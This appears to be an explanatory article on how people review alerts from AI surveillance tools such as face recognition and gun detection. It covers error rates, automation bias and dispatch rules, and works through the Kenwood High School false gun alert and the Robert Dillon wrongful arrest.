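# Human review of AI alerts in surveillance and access control: decisions on work, discipline, arrest and movement

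## How an alert becomes an action, and where a person can intervene

Human review of AI alerts is a person's check of a system's output before anyone acts on it. These systems include cameras that look for guns, face-matching tools that look for wanted or banned people, and software that looks for signs of fraud. When a person or object is close enough to what the operators set a system to look for, it raises an alert, which is a notice of a possible match. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls human oversight the safeguard that every regulatory regime relies on, and gives examples from European data protection law, the EU's AI Act and a judgment on Aadhaar, India's biometric identity system. Much therefore depends on what the reviewer can see, how long they have, and whether rejecting an alert changes what happens next.

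The actions that follow an alert fall into three groups here. Emergency response and law enforcement covers sending armed police to a school, stopping someone on the street and making an arrest. Access to places covers entry to casinos, shops and offices, and border crossings. Work and discipline covers warnings, suspended accounts and dismissals. The groups differ most in how easily the actions can be undone. An armed stop cannot be undone, whereas a company can restore a suspended account in minutes, although it may not do so.

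### From the camera to the appeal

A woman walks past a police camera outside a railway station. Software finds her face in a frame from the camera and turns it into a template, which ROC's *Face Recognition Dictionary* (2018), a vendor's glossary, defines as the numerical encoding of a face. The software compares her template with those of everyone on the watchlist, the set of faces the police are looking for, and gives each pair a similarity score. If a score exceeds a preset threshold, the system raises an alert. Nobody has looked at her yet, but people chose where to point the camera, whom to put on the watchlist and where to set the threshold.

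An officer then compares the two pictures. *Terminology*, the College of Policing's vocabulary for live face recognition, distinguishes a true alert from a confirmed true alert. A true alert means that someone has judged the face in the video to be the face on the watchlist. A confirmed true alert means that officers have engaged the person and established that she is the one they want. Confirmation therefore comes after the stop, and a person stopped on a false alert learns of the mistake at the same time as the police.

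Somebody has to send a message between the review and the stop, and its wording matters. The same score could be reported as "We have her" or as "possible match, check her name." Fitzgerald (2026), in *When Facial Recognition Technology (FRT) Goes Wrong*, reproduces a professional working group's draft disclaimer that would put the words "This is an investigative lead only" on every face-search result. An investigative lead may start an inquiry, but it does not by itself identify anyone or justify an arrest. If the alert is cancelled, the cancellation has to reach everyone who received the original message.

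The record and the appeal come after the action. In the *Human review* page of its audit toolkit, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, tells organisations to log each time a reviewer overrides the system, and why. Without that log, nobody can work out how often reviewers disagree with the system or whether they were right to. For appeals, the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) lists the safeguards UK law requires for significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement: information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention, and a way to contest the result.

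The process is different when detectives search a database with a picture from a past crime. Fitzgerald gives five steps: obtain the probe image (the picture of the unknown person), submit it, let the algorithm find candidates, have a person review the candidate list, and have a second person verify the choice. The tool doesn't raise an alarm or impose time pressure, but the reviewer's job is harder because they have to pick one face from a list.

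### Is this the badge holder, or who is this?

Face verification, or one-to-one matching, checks whether two images show the same person, such as the face at a turnstile and the photo on a badge. Face identification, or one-to-many matching, checks which person in a database, if any, a face belongs to. *Peepers & Pixels* (2025), a paper on how well people recognise low-resolution faces, defines the errors in each. In verification, a false match pairs images of two different people, and a false non-match fails to pair two images of the same person. In identification, a false positive is a match to the wrong person, and a false negative is a failure to find someone who is in the database.

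People mostly encounter face recognition as verification, where it works well. *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, from the Federation of American Scientists, puts the error rate at about one in 1,000, depending on conditions, in controlled settings where the user cooperates, such as unlocking a phone or checking a passport. A search is more prone to false matches because the system can wrongly match a face to any entry in the database. If each comparison has probability $p$ of a false match, and comparisons are independent (an unrealistic assumption), a search of $N$ entries produces at least one false match with probability $1-(1-p)^N$, or roughly $Np$ when $Np$ is small. At one in a million per comparison and 10,000 entries, about 1% of innocent people who pass the camera would set off an alert.

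Operators can compensate for a larger gallery by raising the match threshold, but the system then misses more true matches. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 7*, Grother, Hom and colleagues (2021) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) simulated passengers boarding aircraft. They set the threshold so that about one in 3,333 searches for people not in the gallery would return a match. Miss rates were often three times as high in a gallery of 42,000 people as in one of 420, though sometimes still below 1%. They regard this as a modest loss for a hundredfold increase in gallery size, which seems fair for the better algorithms.

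The same report distinguishes two uses of identification in which errors affect different people. At an aircraft door or an office, people are expected to be in the database and a match lets them in, so a false positive at the aircraft door lets a stranger board. At a casino that excludes compulsive gamblers, most customers are not expected to be in the database and a match keeps them out, so a false positive turns away an innocent customer. Grother and colleagues translate their rate of one in 3,333 into about one mismatch per eight flights, which assumes that no passenger is in the database. They also note that people who aren't in it will make up a very small share of attempts, so wrong boardings should be much rarer. The full rate applies at a casino door, where nearly everyone is absent from the database.

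### What a similarity score means

ROC warns that users can assume nothing about a face-match score without knowing how that algorithm's scores are distributed, and the distribution differs between vendors. A score of 0.8 from one product may be weaker evidence than 0.6 from another, and it does not mean there is an 80% chance that the two faces belong to one person.

Even within one product, a search can return a high score when the person is not in the database. *Contamination at the Operating Point* (2026), which audits the data used to train face recognition models, shows how to measure this. The researchers took 4,000 people from a set of about two million, hid each person's own entry, and searched for them anyway. The best score in each search was therefore for the wrong person. Together, these scores show how high the best wrong match tends to score. If the threshold is set so that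 only 0.1% of them exceed it, the false-positive rate is 0.1%. The same threshold gives a different rate with another model, worse images or a larger database, so a police force that copies a neighbouring force's threshold can't assume it will get the same error rate.

Small changes in the threshold can affect both how many false alerts a system produces and whom it wrongly flags. Biometric Update's *Met Police director says live facial recognition beats accuracy expectation* reports tests by the UK's National Physical Laboratory (NPL) of the algorithm used by London's Metropolitan Police. NPL found no false alerts at a threshold of 0.64 and estimated about one per 6,000 people at 0.6, the default. At 0.58 and 0.56 there were more, and the system wrongly flagged Black people more often than others.

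Some face searches use no threshold. NPL (2025) describes two settings for a database search: the number of top matches to return and the minimum score. If an investigator sets only the number, the search returns the most similar faces whether or not the right person is among them. NIST (2019) calls this mode "investigation" and reserves "identification" for searches with a threshold. It also found that for at least 5% of images, the search often ranks the right person first but with a score too low to tell true matches from false ones, so a person has to judge. SWGDE, a scientific working group on digital evidence, holds that neither a software search nor a trained examiner's comparison of faces gives a positive identification, and that agencies must treat both results only as leads.

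### A worked example

Suppose 100,000 people pass a camera and 5 of them are on the watchlist. The system catches 80% of those 5 and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. That makes 4 true alerts and about 100 false ones (0.1% of 99,995). Precision, the share of alerts that are correct, is 4 out of 104, or just under 4%. It is this low despite the small error rate because so few of the people passing the camera are on the watchlist and so many are not.

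Now add a reviewer.

| What the reviewer does | True alerts left | False alerts left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 4 | 100 | 4% |
| Rejects half of all alerts at random | 2 | 50 | 4% |
| Keeps 95% of true alerts, rejects 90% of false ones | 3.8 | 10 | 28% |
| Keeps 95% of true alerts, rejects 99% of false ones | 3.8 | 1 | 79% |

Before review, the odds that an alert is correct are 4 to 100. Review multiplies those odds by the share of true alerts the reviewer keeps, divided by the share of false alerts the reviewer keeps. A reviewer who keeps 95% of true alerts and rejects 90% of false ones has a factor of 0.95/0.10, or 9.5, and nearly three-quarters of the people that reviewer sends officers after are still the wrong people. Rejecting 99% of false alerts raises the factor to 95. Rejecting alerts at random gives a factor of 1, which leaves the odds unchanged. For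 a surviving alert to be as likely right as wrong, the factor must reach 25, which means the reviewer must reject about 96% of false alerts.

Precision also depends on how many listed people are in the crowd. With 50 instead of 5, the same system reaches about 29% precision without a reviewer.

The College of Policing advises that in most scenarios false alerts should be at most 0.1% of the people who pass, and the Metropolitan Police reports a much lower rate of 0.0003%, according to BBC News' *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. At that rate, the example would produce 0.3 false alerts instead of 100, and precision would be above 90% before anyone reviewed the alerts. But a low false alert rate doesn't guarantee high precision. Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), a campaign group's account of a newspaper report,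 says that the British Transport Police scanned over 330,000 faces and got one alert, which was false. That is also a false alert rate of about 0.0003%, but precision was zero. One alert is far too few to judge the system by, but this case shows that a force that publishes only its false alert rate leaves out precision, which is what matters to the person it stops.

The example also simplifies by giving the reviewer a fixed success rate. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) tested people on false matches from four algorithms at several levels of similarity, and found that their ability to spot the errors depends on the algorithm and its threshold setting. The researchers had expected reviewers to do better with lower-scoring false matches. If they do, a stricter threshold removes the easy errors and leaves the lookalikes, so an organisation could not assume that a rejection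 rate measured at one threshold holds at another.

### Approving, interrupting, looking afterwards

Many systems act without waiting for a reviewer's decision, contrary to the assumption in the table. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, replace the usual distinction between humans "in" and "on" the loop with the question of whether the output would take effect without the person. The person is a gate if the output would not take effect without them, and a switch if the process runs by default but they can stop or change it. Someone who reads the logs afterwards can change only future decisions.

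A gate and a switch differ in what happens when an alert reports a gun and the reviewer is busy on the phone. A gate keeps officers at the station until the reviewer approves the alert, while a switch sends them out unless the reviewer stops them. Whether the delay or the unreviewed response is worse depends on whether the gun is real.

Baum and Laux add that a check still counts as live control, even a day later, if the output has not yet taken effect. They also point out that whether a check counts depends on which decision is meant. For example, if an automated system suspends a driver's account on Monday and a manager reads the case on Wednesday, the manager can still prevent a dismissal but not the two days without income. Companies call such a suspension an interim measure, a temporary restriction while someone checks the case, and may truthfully say that a human makes every final decision.

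Each point at which a person can intervene has a weakness. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes approval of each decision as the strongest but slowest form of control, and one that turns into rubber-stamping when volume rises. Monitoring is more efficient but relies on vigilance, which declines over time. Reviewing aggregate results scales well but catches harm to individuals late, though it is the only way to notice that one camera produces most of the false alerts. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends both real-time oversight of single outputs and a separate "systemic" layer that can retrain or redesign the system.

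### Meaningful review, nominal review and automation bias

A mandatory sign-off is still a gate, "however routine", as Baum and Laux put it. The reviewer's position in the chain therefore does not determine whether the review has any effect. Review is meaningful when the reviewer has the information, competence, time and authority to reach a different result, and nominal when it exists on paper but does not change outcomes in practice.

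The ICO's draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), sets criteria for human review in automated decision-making (ADM). The reviewer should examine the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome, be able to influence that outcome, have the discretion and authority to alter it, have the training to understand the system's logic and limits, and take into account the data behind the decision. They must review every decision before it applies to anyone; spot-checks are not enough. The guidance was still a draft in August 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). In the ICO's example of a review that meets the criteria, a clocking-in system flags an employee for lateness, and a human resources manager reviews the data and decides whether to issue a warning. The example is thin because a manager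 who reads only the clocking data cannot discover that the clock was wrong. To check the alert, the manager needs corroboration, meaning evidence for the same conclusion that does not come from the alert, such as a colleague who saw the employee arrive late.

*Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO's report on recruitment tools, gives an example of human review failing. A manager sees each candidate's answers and a score shown as red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review all the scores, but in practice reads the green candidates' answers properly and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, even though a human clicked the button. It also found that most of the employers it engaged with believed they had meaningful human involvement, but the evidence suggested they did not.

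One cause of nominal review is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's result over other evidence, or to stop looking for other evidence. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) separates a weak form from a strong one. A guard with the weak form, which looks like negligence, ejects a customer without asking for identification. A guard with the strong form defers to the machine, ejecting the customer even after reading a driving licence with a different name on it. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) distinguishes errors of commission, where people act on a wrong suggestion, from errors of omission, where people fail to act because no alert came. In the worked example, the camera missed the fifth listed person, who walks past officers who may have stopped looking because they rely on alerts.

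Jovchevski and colleagues do not count errors as automation bias when the employer gives the reviewer such an unreasonable workload that checking is impossible, though people often do. This distinction seems right, and it matters in practice because training might help a deferential reviewer but won't help one who has four seconds per alert. They also describe the opposite fault, in which people who have seen a system err reject its good advice. An approval rate alone therefore tells us little about how well someone reviews alerts. A reviewer who approves nine alerts in ten is failing badly if precision is 4%, but may be doing the job perfectly if precision is 90%.

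### Why speed squeezes the review

Organisations have good reasons to want these tools. *Police Use of Facial Recognition* (2025), a UK government guide, says that with facial recognition officers can identify or locate a suspect in a few hours and sometimes within minutes. Cameras can also check more people than officers can, since no team of officers could compare 330,000 passengers with a list of faces from memory. The ICO's *Rights related to automated decision making including profiling* accepts that automated decisions can be quicker and more consistent, and a guard who relies on memory and a hunch can be unfair.

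Reviewing alerts uses up staff time that the tool is meant to save. A live alert loses its value once the person has left the area, so the reviewer has only seconds to decide. Wider coverage gives the same staff more alerts to review. The ICO's recruitment report says automated processes necessarily reduce human involvement because they are designed to reduce human labour. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper on policing, calls it incoherent to promise both the savings of automated analysis and the safety of human judgment over that same analysis.

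That paper's criticism applies to general-purpose AI. It considers oversight of narrow tools workable because the reviewer doesn't have to check how the tool works, only whether its output makes sense in a wider context. A face matcher is a narrow tool, so on this view the review can succeed, but only if the reviewer has that wider context. An officer on the street can get some of it by asking for a name, while a reviewer in a control room with two photographs and a score has little more information than the software had.

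## The school gun alert that was cancelled but still brought police

On the evening of 20 October 2025, safety staff in Baltimore County, Maryland, checked an alert from a gun-detection system. Within about two minutes, they correctly concluded that the student in the picture had no gun. They had the footage, the time and the authority to cancel the alert, and did so, which made the review meaningful. But the school's principal hadn't seen the cancellation when she reported the alert. Seventeen minutes after the staff reached their conclusion, armed police arrived at the school and handcuffed the student.

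### From 7:04 to 7:23

Taki Allen, who was 16, was outside Kenwood High School with friends, eating Doritos while he waited for a lift home from football practice. The school's cameras fed software from Omnilert, a Virginia company, which searches footage for objects that resemble firearms and does not identify faces. The school district introduced it in 2023 and had equipped every school by the spring of 2024, using more than 7,000 cameras. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), a joint statement with the county police and a local councilman, gives these times:

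- **7:04 p.m.** Omnilert issues an alert for review.
- **7:05 to 7:06.** Three people review the alert and cancel it: the district's executive director of school safety, its school safety manager, and the Maryland Safe Schools Facilitator with the county police.
- **7:17.** The principal, Kate Smith, reports the alert to the school resource officer, the police officer assigned to the school. Because it is after hours, the officer calls the local precinct.
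- **7:23.** The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

The district and the police had an interest in how this sequence of events looked, but their opponents in court describe much the same sequence. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert Litigation* describes a suit that Allen and three friends filed in November 2026 against Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials. It also puts the cancellation within two minutes of the alert, and the principal's message more than ten minutes after the cancellation.

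Allen said that about eight police cars pulled up and that officers made him kneel and cuffed his hands behind his back. He wondered whether he was about to die, according to the AI Incident Database's *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun* (2025), a copy of a CNN report. Early coverage described one student in handcuffs, but a week later the legal advocacy group Public Justice (2025) said police had also held other students at gunpoint. The lawsuit alleges that officers handcuffed and searched all four students. If so, police treated the other three as suspects because they were standing near the person in the picture.

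### Who checked the image, and what they passed on

The district's statement leaves out a reviewer by describing alerts as going straight from the software to the district's safety staff. Omnilert's spokesman told The Baltimore Banner that the company's monitoring team looked at the image first, "verified" it because it closely resembled a gun being held, and forwarded it within seconds with a short video and the camera's location. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) reports that the district had set aside $560,000 a year for this monitoring service.

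At least five people therefore examined the footage before police arrived: one or more at Omnilert, the three who cancelled the alert, and the principal. The lawsuit alleges that Smith sent the resource officer a screenshot, which would make at least six.

Omnilert's team, by its own account, judged whether the image looked like a gun, and passed on a yes. The district's reviewers then had to either validate the alert and notify the police, or cancel it, in which case nobody would take further action. The principal had nothing to decide, because the district sends alerts and cancellations to administrators only "for awareness", but she passed on the alert without the cancellation. The officers who drove to the school received a report of a person with a weapon, although the original alert was about an object that might be a gun and nobody had found any new evidence since.

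Omnilert's spokesman said the object still looks like a gun to most people, even when they know it isn't one. Police showed the image to Allen, who said it looked like a bag of crisps. Omnilert declined to share the picture, citing its privacy policy, so outsiders can't judge for themselves. But three people rejected the alert within two minutes, which counts against the spokesman's claim, though the video may have helped them. Omnilert's team also got it wrong by the standard in the company's own *The Promise and Limits of AI in Security*, which is that analysts should use body language and setting to confirm that a weapon is actually present, not just that an object looks like one. The paper states that they can typically do this in under ten seconds.

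### Why the principal missed the cancellation

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education reported on its investigation in November 2025, and the Baltimore Banner quotes its findings at length. Fifteen people received the Kenwood notification, five from the school system and ten from the police department. Smith opened it as a text message, followed a link to the video, and paused to enlarge the image. Investigators found that someone zooming in this way on a phone could miss the text announcing the cancellation.

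Smith told them she noticed it only after she had watched the video, tried to contact safety staff, and spoken to police, who said they had cleared the school grounds. She had tried to check with the right people, and if one of them had answered the phone before 7:17, the incident would probably have ended there.

It is also unclear how well district staff knew the procedure. The district's spokeswoman first said Smith had followed protocol by going to the resource officer. By Thursday, three days after the incident, she said the district expects administrators to work directly with central security staff. The district told investigators that principals had received in-person training before the system went live, but it produced no attendance logs, and the inspector general's office could not verify the claim.

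Calling a notification "for awareness" does little to stop its recipient from acting on it. A principal who sees an apparent gun at her school and can't reach the safety office has good reason to call the police, whatever her formal role. Charles County, another Maryland district with the same software, avoids this by sending alerts only to its security team. "Principals are not security experts," its safety director, Jason Stoddard, told the *Banner*. He said the district had no false positives, but he also described contacting the parents of flagged students who turned out to be playing with toy weapons. Those are also false alerts, though Charles County seems to have avoided responding to them with armed police.

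The facilitator who helped cancel the alert worked with the county police, so at least one person on the police side knew by 7:06 that it was false, but the officers who went to the school apparently did not. The inspector general also found that the district loses control over alert notifications once law enforcement is involved, according to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*.

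### Whether the system worked

Omnilert expressed regret and acknowledged a false positive, but said that "the process functioned as intended". The superintendent, Myriam Rogers, defended the program similarly in The Independent, saying it was supposed to signal an alert so that humans could take a look, and it did. Both statements fairly describe the first two minutes but don't cover the next seventeen. An alert process that ends with guns pointed at a student has to include what people do with the alert. Branch (2025) argues more bluntly in *Handcuffed for Eating Doritos* that if this counts as success, people must question the systems themselves.

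The police department said its officers responded "appropriately and proportionally based on the information provided at the time". That may be true of the officers at the scene, but it doesn't explain why they had worse information than the facilitator.

Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, said there had been no threat to justify pointing eight guns at a 16-year-old. A month later Allen was in therapy and avoiding the benches where police had found him. Allen is Black, and Davis also believes that race played a part. The inspector general's office found no bias, reasoning that the software analyzes moving objects and does not consider race or gender. That reasoning does not rule out bias, because software with no information about race can still make more mistakes with some groups than with others. Testing for that would require comparing false alerts across groups of students. The finding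 also covers only the software, so it leaves open Davis's other question of whether the principal would have called the police about white students.

### What the county changed, and two later alarms

The schools and the police reviewed the incident at the request of County Councilman Julian Jones. They agreed to add reminders about Omnilert to annual safety training, to have administrators take concerns to one of two named directors, and to remind resource officers of after-hours procedures. The district retrained administrators and its police partners in November. The inspector general's office recommended that the district also review how many people receive alerts, train staff and police twice a year, and have everyone use the Omnilert app instead of text messages so that they all see an alert in the same format. The district said it would adopt the recommendations.

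Moving to the app is probably the most useful of these because it changes what a worried principal sees, whereas the training depends on her remembering a rule while looking at what may be a gun. The plaintiffs' lawyers, an interested party, propose that the dispatch system log cancellations automatically, and that dispatchers check an alert's status before sending anyone and tell officers when a call began with an AI alert. A dispatcher who checked the status at 7:17 would have found that staff had cancelled the alert eleven minutes earlier. The check would also have to cover calls to a local precinct, since the Kenwood report came in that way.

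On a Friday evening a few weeks after the incident, another Omnilert alert brought police to Parkville High School in the same district. WMAR's *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school* reports that staff moved students while officers searched the building and found no weapon. Hoodline's *False Alarm at Parkville High School Questions AI Security* (2025) puts the disruption at around 5 p.m. If safety staff had validated that alert, as the county's procedure requires before police respond, the failure at Parkville differed from the one at Kenwood because the reviewers reached the wrong answer.

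That seems to have happened at a middle school in Oviedo, Florida, which uses a rival system from ZeroEyes. Jacobs, in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet*, reports that the software took a student's clarinet for a gun, the company's human analysts failed to stop the alert, and the school went into lockdown. Better delivery of cancellations would not have helped there because nobody had cancelled the alert.

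### How often the alerts are right

The best public figures come from the Maryland inspector general. Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects the software initially flagged. Of the alerts that reached the district between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required notifying the police.

If the two figures describe the same stream of alerts, then out of every 10,000 initial flags about 400 reach the district and fewer than 4 need police. If the vendor's reviewers let every real gun through, they raise the chance that an alert is correct by a factor of about 25, but it is still below 1%. According to the lawsuit, the software assigned the Kenwood image a 90% probability of showing a firearm, but a score like that can't mean much on its own when so few forwarded alerts call for a police response.

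The lawsuit claims, based on the inspector general's finding, that more than 99% of alerts were false positives. Matthews points out that this doesn't follow, because some alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. An alert for a replica is still false if the system is looking for real guns, but it is a much more forgivable error than an alert for a crisp packet, and a school may well want to know about the replica.

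Much less is known about how many guns these systems miss. A student wounded in the January 2025 shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville sued Omnilert in May 2026, alleging that its software was running but failed to detect the gunman's handgun before he fired. No court has ruled on the allegation. Carder (2026), in *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?*, reports that a detection system in one district identified six real firearms. Finding those guns is a real benefit, but calculating a detection rate would also require the number of guns the cameras missed. Jacobs notes that ZeroEyes has published little about its accuracy and that few independent evaluations of it exist.

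Maryland has begun a two-year study of how to detect weapons in schools and report them quickly to police. The Maryland Center for School Safety's *MCSS Interim Report 2025* (2025) describes the first phase, which focused on documenting which systems each district uses. That is a sensible start, but a school board can't learn from a list of systems how often they are right.

### Should police wait for the check?

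Some people would send police before anyone verifies an alert, because a late response to a real gunman can lead to deaths, which are worse than the fright of a false alarm. Omnilert argues that in most shootings, including those at Uvalde and Sandy Hook, the attacker was outside and visible on camera first, so detection could give people more time before the first shot. *A Panic Button May Have Saved Lives in Ga. School Shooting* (Peetz, 2024) reports that law enforcement officials think the quick use of an alert system at Apalachee High School may have saved lives, with officers arriving within minutes. Waiting for review also creates the risk that a reviewer will mistakenly cancel an alert about a real gun.

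The asymmetry is real, but these examples support it less than they seem to. At Apalachee the emergency was already under way, so the case favours passing on a known emergency quickly, not skipping the check on a doubtful one. At Antioch the gunman fired ten rounds in about 17 seconds, according to the Campus Alert Archive, an unofficial record of school alerts. No police car could have arrived in that time. Extra minutes help most before the shooting starts or when it lasts a long time. In a short attack, locked doors may help more than a faster police response.

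The Kenwood times allow a rough comparison of three rules. Suppose police always arrive six minutes after a report, as they did after the principal's, and the district's review always takes two minutes.

| Rule | If the gun is real, police arrive at | With no gun, as at Kenwood |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatch at once | 7:10 | Armed officers arrive at 7:10, unaware of the cancellation |
| Dispatch after verification | 7:12 | Nobody sets off |
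| Dispatch at once, with the alert's status attached | 7:10 | Officers set off, learn of the cancellation at 7:06 and turn back |

Verification takes two minutes. The district's staff have received thousands of alerts since 2023. If that means at least 2,000 over two years, immediate dispatch would have sent armed officers to a school nearly three times a day. Fewer than 20 of those 2,000 trips would have needed police, who would have arrived two minutes sooner. Each of the other 1,980 or so would have carried some risk of what happened to Allen, or worse. Favouring immediate dispatch therefore means accepting at least 99 needless armed responses to save two minutes on each necessary one. Omnilert itself argues against automatic responses on similar grounds, saying that frequent false alarms teach responders to hesitate.

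Attaching the review status to the alert seems to combine the advantages of both approaches. With a six-minute drive, it would have left four minutes to call the officers back, but there is less time when police are closer. During the school day, a resource officer may already be in the building and could reach the student before anyone finishes the review. An "unverified" label might make that officer more cautious, or it might make no difference once the officer has heard the word "gun". Patrol officers would still set off three times a day, and they might stop hurrying.

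For a district with Baltimore County's figures, sending police only after someone verifies the alert seems the better rule, as long as the check can be done within a couple of minutes at any hour. If nobody responds in that time, sending police with the alert marked as unverified is a reasonable fallback. Schools could also lock the doors at once and hold the police until the check is done, since staff can unlock a door in seconds. Locking the doors before the check still has drawbacks, as the lockdown over the clarinet showed.

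Speed alone is a poor guide to how well a review works. Omnilert advertises verification in as little as three seconds, but at Kenwood the vendor's fast check passed a false alert that the district's slower check caught. Police were still called by a route that bypassed the review, and they arrived 19 minutes after the alert. A validated alert would have brought them in about eight minutes.

Baltimore County already had the second rule on 20 October. Police were to be sent only after safety staff had validated an alert, but Smith and the resource officer bypassed this step without knowing that staff had already cancelled the alert. A dispatch rule therefore also requires that every copy of an alert show its current status, not only the copy in the safety office. A screenshot doesn't update. If Smith sent one, as the lawsuit alleges, it would have shown the same apparent gun at 7:17 as the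 original alert did at 7:04.

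## Arrests that began with a police face search

Three people at Kenwood High School had two minutes to check an alert and got it right. Police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, arrested the wrong man even though a detective had more than seven months between receiving a face match and applying for a warrant. Time pressure explains many bad reviews, but it doesn't explain the one in Jacksonville Beach. When police search a database with a picture from a past crime, the quality of the check depends mostly on whether anyone looks for evidence that didn't come from the software.

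### From a still image to a warrant

Software ranks stored photographs, such as mugshots and driving licence photos, by how closely they resemble the probe image. An analyst then decides whether to pass on a name from the list. A detective who receives the name may show a witness that person's photograph in a line-up, alongside "fillers", photographs of people known to be innocent. The detective then swears a statement for a judge, who issues an arrest warrant if it shows probable cause, meaning enough evidence for a reasonable belief that this person committed the crime.

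Lawyers from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) are suing on behalf of Robert Dillon, the man arrested in the Jacksonville Beach case. Their *First Amended Complaint* (2026) points out that at most one person on a candidate list can be the culprit. Florida's shared police system, FACES, held over 38.5 million images in 2022. Even if only one in a million comparisons between different people reached a given score, about 38 wrong faces would reach it in a search of that many images.

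The analyst sees the other faces the search returned, but the detective may receive only one name, and the judge reads a sentence about it. The detective and the judge can each easily assume that someone earlier in the process checked the match.

### Why a line-up adds so little

A line-up is weak corroboration of a face search match, even though the witness chooses from her own memory. The software selects a candidate from millions of photographs because he resembles the culprit. Police then choose fillers who resemble the candidate, so the fillers will usually look less like the culprit than the candidate does. A witness who picks the face closest to the one she remembers will therefore tend to pick the candidate, even if he is innocent.

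Suppose, using invented numbers, that a witness picks the culprit 60% of the time when his photograph is in the line-up. If police found an innocent suspect through a car registration, she might pick him 10% of the time, so her choice multiplies the odds of guilt by six. If software found the innocent suspect by his face, she might pick him 50% of the time, and her choice multiplies the odds by only 1.2. If the chance of guilt was 20% before the line-up, her choice raises it to 60% in the first case and 23% in the second. A detective who gives her choice the same weight in both cases will be far too confident in the second.

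Dillon's lawyers argue that the witness's choice merely repeats the match. That seems slightly too strong, because a witness may remember a voice, a walk or a height that the camera didn't capture. They also report that in more than half of the 15 known wrongful arrests in the United States, a witness picked the software's lookalike from a set of photographs. This shows that the error happens, but not how often, because a count of arrests leaves out cases in which a witness rejects the candidate and police drop him.

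Some line-ups add no evidence to a face search because the witness has seen only the same footage. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 over the theft of watches from a shop in October 2018. The footage was dark, and the thief wore a hat and never looked into the camera, according to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2024) in his case. A security contractor for the shop, who had watched the footage but hadn't seen the theft, picked Williams out of a line-up. He spent about 30 hours in custody.

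### Robert Dillon and the 93% match

Shortly before midnight on 2 November 2023, a man at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach repeatedly asked a girl under 12 to leave with him. She refused and called her mother, and he left. Nine months later a deputy arrested Dillon, a self-employed crabber, at his home in Fort Myers, more than 300 miles away. Dillon spent the night in jail and pledged the title to his truck to post bond. Prosecutors dropped the charge more than two months later, after his lawyer gave them evidence that he had been at work on the day of the incident, according to Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man*.

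Dillon sued in June 2026. The original suit, the ACLU's *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach* (2026), also named the sheriff of Pinellas County, whose office runs FACES. In the July version, Dillon's lawyers dropped the sheriff and no longer specify which database police searched. WUWF's *How an AI facial recognition tool led to a Florida man's wrongful arrest* (2026) identifies it as FACES. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office has declined to comment because of the lawsuit, so the details below are mostly allegations from Dillon's side, which no court has tested.

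| Person | What they had, as alleged | What they passed on |
|---|---|---|
| Officer David Cohill | Security footage on a restaurant computer | Two phone photographs of the screen, with the man's face turned and partly in shadow |
| Sergeant James Walters, Jacksonville Sheriff's Office | A list of possible matches | One name, as "a 93% match on facial features" |
| Officer Scott O'Connell, lead investigator | The match, a witness's choice, Dillon's denial, a negative number-plate search, and a remark that the man was a regular customer | The match and the witness's choice |
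| Judge London Kite | O'Connell's warrant application | A signed arrest warrant |

O'Connell had access to the footage itself and could easily have sent it to other agencies. His opponents believe he instead sent the phone pictures, which had the glare and blurring that come from photographing a screen. Walters allegedly searched with them without checking their quality or having a colleague review the result.

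The 93% was a similarity score, not a 93% chance that Dillon was the man. O'Connell could not interpret it without the other candidates' scores. If the next man on the list had scored 92%, the figure would have been almost useless for identifying Dillon. According to the ACLU, nothing indicates that O'Connell asked about other candidates, and Walters's email is believed to have included no warning that the result was only a lead.

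O'Connell phoned Dillon the same day and said he was convinced Dillon was the suspect. Dillon replied that he lived in Fort Myers, had never been to Jacksonville Beach, and had a distinctive scar running from his hairline to his nose. He agreed to let local police visit him, but nobody came. When he called the Fort Myers and Jacksonville Beach police to ask about the call, both told him it sounded like a hoax or a scam.

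In January 2024 another officer showed six photographs to Brenda Wilson, the restaurant manager, first one by one and then all together. She was "100%" sure that Dillon was the man. Wilson had been busy during the incident and hadn't heard everything the man said to the girl, but she knew him as a regular customer, so she could recognize his face better than a stranger could. Her identification of Dillon was very hard to believe, though, because he lived more than 300 miles away and was unlikely to be a regular at that restaurant. O'Connell used her choice of photograph and, according to the lawsuit, left out her remark that the man was a regular customer.

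O'Connell did look for some outside evidence. An analyst searched number-plate records covering three days around the incident and found no record of either of Dillon's two vehicles in the county. Dillon's lawyers overstate this result when they treat it as evidence that the vehicles weren't there, because cameras don't cover every road and Dillon could have travelled another way. Still, the result should have made O'Connell less confident, and he allegedly never followed it up.

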